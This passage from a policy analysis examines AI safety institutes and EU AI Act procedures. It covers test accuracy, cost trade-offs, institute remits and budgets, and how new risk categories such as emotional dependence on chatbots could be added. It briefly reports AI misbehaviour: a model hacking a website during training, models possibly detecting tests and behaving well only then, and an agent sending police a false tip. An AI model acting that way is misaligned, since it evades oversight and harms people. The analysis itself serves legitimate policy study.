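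Access also helps evaluators stay ahead of attackers. Barnett and Thiergart explain that evaluators can conclude that a model adds no misuse risk only if they are better than attackers at finding what it can do. Evaluators may have that advantage if they can test a version without safety training or train the model further. Attackers can do much the same once anyone can download the weights, so a finding of no added risk is less reliable for the open models that Kyle told AISI to test.

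### Can anyone check the results and act on them?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that its tests gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". In its work on crime, for example, staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as running an embezzlement scheme that auditors wouldn't notice, and gave reworded versions to a range of models. Another model graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI can tell a developer which requests get through, and the developer can train its model to refuse them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies have used AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. However, the crime test measures whether the model complies, so a substantial reply could still be bad advice.

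Barnett and Thiergart object that a successful test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that evaluators can't reliably forecast what the next model will do. Company safety frameworks often rely on precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give some warning. But the gap could be too short to notice, or both could appear at once. If a model pursues its own aims, testing it after training may also be too late, because the developer could lose control of it during training or internal use. The OpenAI model that hacked the Australian website did so during training.

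Khlaaf and Myers West also object that capability tests can't show that a system is safe for a particular use. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for its intended use, not vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, an institute that tests a general-purpose model can't say whether an army could safely use it to choose targets.

The institutes mostly accept these limits. AISI's founding paper said that evaluations alone were not enough. A lower bound is still useful, because one successful attack can justify a safeguard whatever else the evaluators missed. Tests are therefore better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, and their value depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

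### When is a test worth following?

Suppose, for example, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, and safeguards costing 5 prevent all of it. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 10 per model, while safeguards cost 5 per model, so without a test the developer should safeguard every model.

Now suppose a good test catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 safe models, so 180 models get safeguards, at a cost of 900. The ten dangerous models it misses cost another 1,000, which brings the total to 1,900, or 1.9 per model. That is 3.1 less than safeguarding every model, so 3.1 is the most anyone should pay to run the test on each model.

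A weak test catches only 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 40% of safe ones. It flags 420 models, which cost 2,100 to safeguard, and misses 40 dangerous ones, which cost 4,000. Following the test costs 6.1 per model, while safeguarding every model costs 5 per model, so the developer should ignore the test.

Safeguards are worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If a model passes the good test, that chance falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the developer can leave the safeguards off. If it passes the weak test, the chance is still 6.9%, so the developer should use the safeguards whatever the result. The weak test has no value here because it can't change the decision.

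The next table adds a case in which the harm is ten times as large and everything else is the same.

| Policy | Average cost if the harm is 100 | Average cost if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 10 | 100 |
| Safeguards on every model | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the good test | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| Follow the weak test | 6.1 | 42.1 |

With the larger harm, even the good test is worse than safeguarding everything, because each missed model now counts as a loss of 1,000. A test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models before anyone should rely on it. Two parts of the case for concentrating on these risks, their severity and their measurability, are therefore in tension, because the more extreme the harm, the more accurate a test must be before a pass justifies leaving the safeguards off.

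Engineers in other industries set high standards for this reason. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale for protective systems on which the lowest level allows a failure rate of up to 10% and the highest allows at most 0.01%. A test that misses 10% of dangers would barely meet the lowest level, though the comparison is loose because the scale applies to equipment that has to work in an emergency.

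Very large harms may also be less likely. If the harm is 1,000 but only 1% of models are dangerous, following the good test gives an expected loss of 1.54, again much better than safeguarding everything. The value of testing for catastrophes therefore depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows.

The value of a test also depends on whether developers act on its alarms. In the original example, if developers ignore half of the good test's alarms, the average cost rises from 1.9 to 5.95. Requiring safeguards on every model would then be better, if developers complied. AISI cannot enforce either policy.

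An accurate test is a good reason to spend money on testing. The lack of one is no reason to neglect a hazard, because a 10% chance of losing 100 is just as bad when nobody can test for it. Such a hazard needs some other instrument, and which one depends on how the harm develops:

- **Precaution** suits sudden harms. Every model gets the safeguards, at a cost of 5.
- **Monitoring** suits slow ones. Suppose the harm of 100 builds up by 10 a year, and monitoring that costs 1 reveals it after the first year, when the safeguards can still stop the rest. The average cost is 1 plus 10% of 15, or 2.5.
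- **Social research** helps when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Suppose the 10% is an average of two equally plausible estimates, 1% and 19%. A study that settled the matter would let developers skip the safeguards in the first case, at an expected cost of 1, and use them in the second, at a cost of 5. The average is 3, so the study is worth up to 2 per model.

Emotional dependence on chatbots suits monitoring, and AISI's surveys already do some of this. A model's tendency to escape control probably calls for precaution, since a model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it detected the test. AISI's control research is a form of precaution. It aims to limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, and it doesn't depend on predicting the misbehaviour.

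### Does a narrow remit protect an institute?

When the American institute was renamed in June 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the continuation of its core mission reflected bipartisan support (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A year later, a House committee voted unanimously to advance a measure that would write the institute into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

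At the same committee meeting, Luz Rivas, a Democrat, had planned to amend a separate bill so that NIST could study how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered the amendment, and she gave it up. The chairman replied that he encouraged robust debate. The episode supports the argument for staying narrow, because an institute that had to study such subjects would probably have had a harder time winning a unanimous vote.

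Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, instead called the new name a pivot away from reducing long-term risk and holding developers accountable, and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Later events also suggest that a narrow remit offers limited protection. Under the same administration that wrote this remit, the agency lost its director, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and stayed silent about particular models.

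British experience doesn't support the argument either. A Conservative government founded AISI with a very wide remit in November 2023, and Labour won power the following July. In November 2024 AISI was still testing models' effects on society, and Labour ministers planned to put it on a statutory footing. They narrowed the remit only in February 2025. The wide remit therefore survived a change of government, which the narrow one hasn't yet faced. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, welcomed the "clearer, more focused remit", which may well make an institute easier to run, but that doesn't show it is more likely to survive a change of government.

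The best reply is that American politics are more hostile to work on bias than British politics were in 2024. NIST removed fairness from its consortium agreement within weeks of the change of president, and an institute known for work on fairness might have closed. This is plausible, but nobody can check it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress will soon provide a partial test of whether support for the narrow remit extends across parties.

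### Who deals with the other harms?

Kyle argued that his department already dealt with bias through other programmes. The principle is sensible, because two public bodies shouldn't do the same work. AISI's founding paper also said it should avoid duplication, and listed others already working on AI's effects on society, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. But the paper planned for AISI's evaluations to build on their work. So in 2023 the government treated other researchers' work as a reason for AISI to test for bias with their help, and by 2025 ministers were using the department's other programmes as a reason for AISI to stop.

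The two bodies named above are not regulators and have no right to examine an unreleased model. Regulators have legal powers, but some new harms don't clearly fall under any regulator's authority. The Associated Press describes an AI agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. It also quotes computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task like booking a flight. Checking only that the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

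An institute could help other bodies without studying every harm itself. The founding paper suggested that AISI might collect and share data on how people use AI, support a process for the public to report harms, and help companies disclose information about their systems to the bodies responsible for public safety. These tasks would cost less than a research team for each hazard. If ministers also gave regulators access to models before release, the regulators could take over responsibility for bias and test for it themselves.

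### How large should the institutes be?

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that CAISI+, an enlarged version of CAISI, would cost $67m to $155m a year, plus $155m to $275m to set up. CAISI now costs up to $10m a year. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its director would be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks, with authority to issue urgent warnings. Between 40% and 60% of its staff would do technical research, and 25% to 35% would work on security, including attempts to misuse models. The plan doesn't include a team to work on AI's wider effects on society.

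The bill that the House committee approved in June would allow $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100m, then withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know how much the institute needed. By November, House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill with $100m a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress met, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That would total $300m over three years, while the cheapest version of CAISI+ would cost at least $356m over the same period, including the set-up.

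A larger budget weakens one argument for concentrating. An institute with $10m has to choose between subjects, but AISI has more money and covers six kinds of risk. If Congress funded CAISI+, the institute could afford a small team to study effects such as emotional dependence, so its narrow mandate would have to be justified by secrecy, severity or politics.

Nobody has shown that the extra money would buy tests as accurate as the good one in the example. Evaluators can't calculate how many dangerous models their weapons tests miss, because they have no set of models known to be dangerous. They could partly estimate the miss rate by training a hidden ability into some models and asking a separate team to find it. A team that found 18 out of 20 would have missed 10%, although a planted ability may be easier to find than one that nobody expected. The Federation of American Scientists wants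 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study the rigour of CAISI+'s work. A trial like this would give the Academies results to assess before Congress renewed the money.

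## How can a new risk category be added?

A British minister can add a risk to AISI's remit by writing a letter, as Peter Kyle did with crime in 2025. The EU's rules are harder to change because they set duties for companies as well as work for officials. They also have the most detailed procedure for adding new risks.

### The routes into the EU's rules

The Code of Practice requires developers to assess the four specified risks in every case and to search for others. The steps of the search are in the Code's text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online.

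Developers start the search from five broad types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, threats to economic security, concentration of power and harm to public mental health. Each developer then lists the risks its own model could pose. It must consider incidents, what it has learned from users, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the AI Act's scientific panel has published.

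Next the developer narrows the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Six other characteristics strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, such as how quickly it could occur and how hard it would be to reverse. The developer also considers the model itself, including how persuasive it is, whether it tends to deceive and how many people use it.

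A new risk that passes screening gets nearly the same treatment as the four existing categories. The developer writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The main difference is how the developer decides what is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example for hacking. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For any other risk, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. So the Code requires measurable tiers for the risks already on the list but does not always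 require them for new ones, which is the opposite of what a critic of the streetlight effect would expect.

A developer that adds a risk in this way adds it only for itself. Making a fifth risk compulsory for every signatory requires revising the Code. Under Article 56(8) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate". The article sets no date. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted a review about every two years, which would put the first in the summer of 2027. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates in very rare cases.

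The scientific panel offers another route. Under the European Commission's *Article 90* text, it can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". That wording isn't confined to the four risks, so the panel could warn about mental health. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a web copy of the panel's rules. The European Commission says the panel has 60 independent experts, so 31 votes would be enough with every seat filled. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. Because an alert is about one model, it wouldn't add a category to the Code, although developers would have to consider whatever the panel made public.

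Finally, legislators can amend the Act. *Article 112* requires a yearly check, but only of the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. The first general review is due by August 2029. The European Commission can propose amendments sooner if it thinks they are necessary.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own search | The developer | What that developer assesses | Before each release, at least |
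| Revision of the Code | AI Office | The compulsory list for all signatories | No fixed date |
| Alert | A majority of the panel | Whether the Commission investigates a model | Any time |
| Yearly check of the Act | Commission | Banned practices and high-risk uses, if legislators or the Commission then act | Every year |
| General review of the Act | Commission | Any part of the Act, if legislators agree | By August 2029, then every four years |

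Changing Annex XIII of the Act would not add a risk category. The annex lists the criteria for deciding which models count as posing systemic risk, such as computing power and number of users. The Commission can change these criteria by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given by legislators. If it added the number of users under 18, some models behind companion chatbots might become subject to the systemic-risk duties, but their developers would have no new duty to assess emotional dependence.

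The chairs want the Commission to use its powers over coverage to keep the duties limited to a few companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that mark within a few years. They would raise the threshold or add other tests.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Someone at a developer would probably have to raise this risk first. They would have good reason to, because the Code includes public mental health among its examples. They could also cite AISI's research on people who turn to chatbots for companionship. The table roughly rates the risk against the Code's characteristics.

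| Characteristic | Required? | Does emotional dependence have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Yes | Unknown |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Yes | Likely, if millions of people are affected |
| Can spread at scale | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with capability | No | Unknown |
| Grows with the number of users | No | Yes |
| Develops quickly | No | Probably not; it takes weeks or months |
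| Sets off other risks | No | Possibly, by making users easier to manipulate |
| Hard to reverse | No | Unknown |
| A few actors or events can do great harm | No | Yes; one update can change a chatbot for every user |

The requirement in the first row is the hardest to meet. Under the middle reading, which Hacker and colleagues prefer, the best models would have to make dependence markedly worse than weaker models do. A survey can't show that, because it doesn't compare models. Researchers would have to assign people at random to an older or a newer chatbot, let them use it for a few months, and count how many had become dependent.

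Suppose 4% of people using the old model became dependent and 6% of those using the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 1,900 people in each group. The difference would be well worth detecting, because it would mean a million more dependent people if the new model had 50 million users in the EU. But newer models would probably come out before the trial ended, as happened during the laboratory trial on biology. The developer would also have to choose a definition of dependence. Fewer people would meet a stricter definition, so the trial would have to be larger.

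The Code doesn't demand such a trial. Developers may make qualitative estimates and gather evidence from interviews, surveys and public forums. Its preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can fully assess with the available data. A developer that took this seriously could identify the risk now and set its own criterion, such as delaying an update if users in a four-week pilot begin to neglect their friends.

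The developer has little incentive to identify a new risk, and the process is most likely to stall at this step. A company that identifies a fifth risk must analyse it, monitor it after release and justify its decision to proceed. A rival that decides the same risk isn't specific to advanced models avoids all of that work. The AI Office could challenge the rival's reasoning, but without a comparison of models, neither side could prove its case.

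A risk could also be missed because responsibility is divided between companies. Many people talk to companion apps that one company has built on another's model. The app company knows how long its users talk and how often they come back, but the model's developer has the duty to look for systemic risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents and argues that duties based on disclosure by developers work poorly when responsibility is divided. Chatbots run by the model's own developer are an easier case. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office supervises most of these products as well as their underlying models, so it could ask one company about both.

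If no developer acted, the panel could do so. It would need evidence about a particular model, such as internal data showing that people used it for longer and longer while their wellbeing declined. Outside experts rarely have such data. But the panel may include information it has gathered on its own initiative, so independent research and AISI's public findings could fill some of the gap.

The AI Office might also be slow to notice the evidence. The chairs complained in July 2025 that its staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development. They recommended a separate foresight unit. The problem is probably worse for emotional dependence, because a unit of people with technical backgrounds would be more likely to spot a new hacking ability than a rise in loneliness.

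A developer could assess emotional dependence on chatbots without a new category by treating it as part of harmful manipulation, which is already compulsory to assess. AISI does something similar in its research agenda, where it studies one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots as part of "human influence" because these bonds leave people open to manipulation. But assessing dependence this way would cover only part of the problem. Someone who stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company has been harmed even if nobody has manipulated them.

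### Has anyone used these procedures?

Legislators have already amended the Act to cover a subject the Code had left optional. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The preamble explaining the bans notes that the Act's list of banned practices must be kept under review, but it cites no finding from the Commission's yearly check.

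The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to produce this material and systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Legislators signed it about 23 months after the Act entered into force, so adding a hazard to EU law can be fairly quick when the political will exists. The preamble attributes the urgency to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude images.

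These bans don't affect what the Code requires, and it may not be possible to ban other hazards in the same way. A nude image of a real person made without consent is always harmful, so a regulator can prove the harm by showing what the system produces. But most conversations with a companion chatbot do no harm, and many may help. Legislators could instead treat companion chatbots as high-risk, which would place duties on the companies that sell them. However, companionship isn't one of the eight areas on the high-risk list, and the Commission doesn't have to report on the need for new areas until August 2028.

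The evidence on the Code's open search is less encouraging. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 covered weapons, hacking, automated AI research and models acting on their own. Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation. None had a danger level for mental health, discrimination or concentrated power. In its example framework, which any developer may copy, METR keeps the open search and tells developers to define tiers for every risk they select, "not just the four key risks". But the August 2025 draft has headings with tiers to fill in only for those four. A November 2025 version from METR, which also covers California's law, still always includes the four and leaves any others to the developer. Developers who copy the framework could omit other risks without intending to, because a busy compliance team will probably complete only the headings it is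 given.

The Code's forecasts may have the same bias. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach the next tier of danger, but only for risks that have tiers. They may pool these estimates with other companies. A developer that added emotional dependence as a risk but judged it by some other criterion wouldn't have to forecast it, so a shared forecast would naturally be about the four specified risks.

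Developers can also test for a risk that the Code doesn't list. In October 2025 OpenAI, one of the Code's largest signatories, said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The tests measure how a model replies to such users, but they don't show whether using the model makes people dependent. The company can also drop the tests at any time.

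It is harder to tell whether the scientific panel has been effective. Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so the public may not learn of one that the Commission decided not to pursue.

### How other lists change

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's technology department to advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Like Annex XIII, this review concerns who is covered, and it doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. If chatbots caused a wave of mental illness, the department could recommend covering more companies, but SB 53 still wouldn't require those companies to assess mental illness.

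New York's amended RAISE Act creates an oversight office that will report annually. Its reports could draw attention to a missing hazard, but the list of risks is in the statute, so the legislature would have to add it.

AISI has the most flexible arrangement. In its 2025 agenda, it said that its list of domains "may change over time" as it gathered evidence from government, society and the national security services on emerging risks, and it promised to "scan the horizon". It didn't say who could propose a risk, what evidence they would need or when it would next review the list. The only emerging area it named was child sexual abuse material, which Kyle had already stressed in February when he announced the new criminal misuse team. Staff and ministers may simply have agreed that the problem was urgent, but the example doesn't show that the institute can find a risk ministers haven't noticed.

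### Which design works best?

A closed list suits a law with penalties. California can fine a company that breaks SB 53, so the company needs to know in advance what it must assess, and a phrase like "any other serious risk" would give it little guidance. An institute such as AISI faces no fine for studying the wrong hazard, so a closed list would protect no one and would stop staff from responding to unexpected risks.

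Critics commonly object that open-ended clauses are vague and burdensome. Vagueness lets a careless developer do almost nothing, while a careful one may commission dozens of studies to be safe. Small companies suffer most because they have the fewest lawyers.

Searching for risks can take much less time than assessing them fully. Suppose that screening a risk takes two days and a full assessment takes 100. A developer that screens 20 risks and assesses one of them needs 140 days, while assessing all 20 would take 2,000. The Code already works roughly like this, asking for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. So the burden is manageable, but the vagueness is a more serious problem. A developer could screen the same 20 risks, write "not specific to advanced capabilities" beside each and assess none of them.

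Publishing the reasons would make that harder. In METR's example framework, the developer publicly explains why it included or excluded each risk. If three companies rejected emotional dependence and a fourth accepted it, outsiders could compare their arguments. The AI Office could also publish a short list of candidate risks every year and ask each developer to respond. It could probably do this without revising the Code, because developers already have to consider relevant information that the AI Office makes public.

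Other designs try to keep the existing names from becoming permanent. With an expiry date, a named risk would drop off the list after, say, three years unless officials renewed it with fresh evidence. They would then have to justify old entries as carefully as new ones. But a rare and terrible risk, such as an engineered pathogen, could lapse after three years without an incident, so it would be safer for the date to trigger a review instead of a deletion. Renewal can also become a formality. The Commission's power to make delegated acts under the AI Act lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

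A reserved share of the budget would provide money, which an open clause doesn't. If AISI set aside 5% of its £60m a year for hazards outside its named domains, it would have £3m a year for them, more than the EU's entire contract for social risks. Managers could defeat the purpose by calling a cyber project "emerging", so someone outside the main teams would have to choose the projects. Some of the money would go to hazards that turned out to be trivial, but learning that would be worth the expense if the institute published the result.

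Horizon scanning costs less, but its usefulness depends on who does it and what happens to their findings. Like the WHO's placeholder for an unknown disease, it prepares for a danger that nobody can yet name. An institute's director can ignore a scanning team that reports to them. The team would have more influence if the director had to answer each proposal in writing within, say, three months and publish the answer unless it was secret. The reserved budget could then pay for a first study of any risk the director accepted, so that research on something like emotional dependence could start without a new minister or a scandal.
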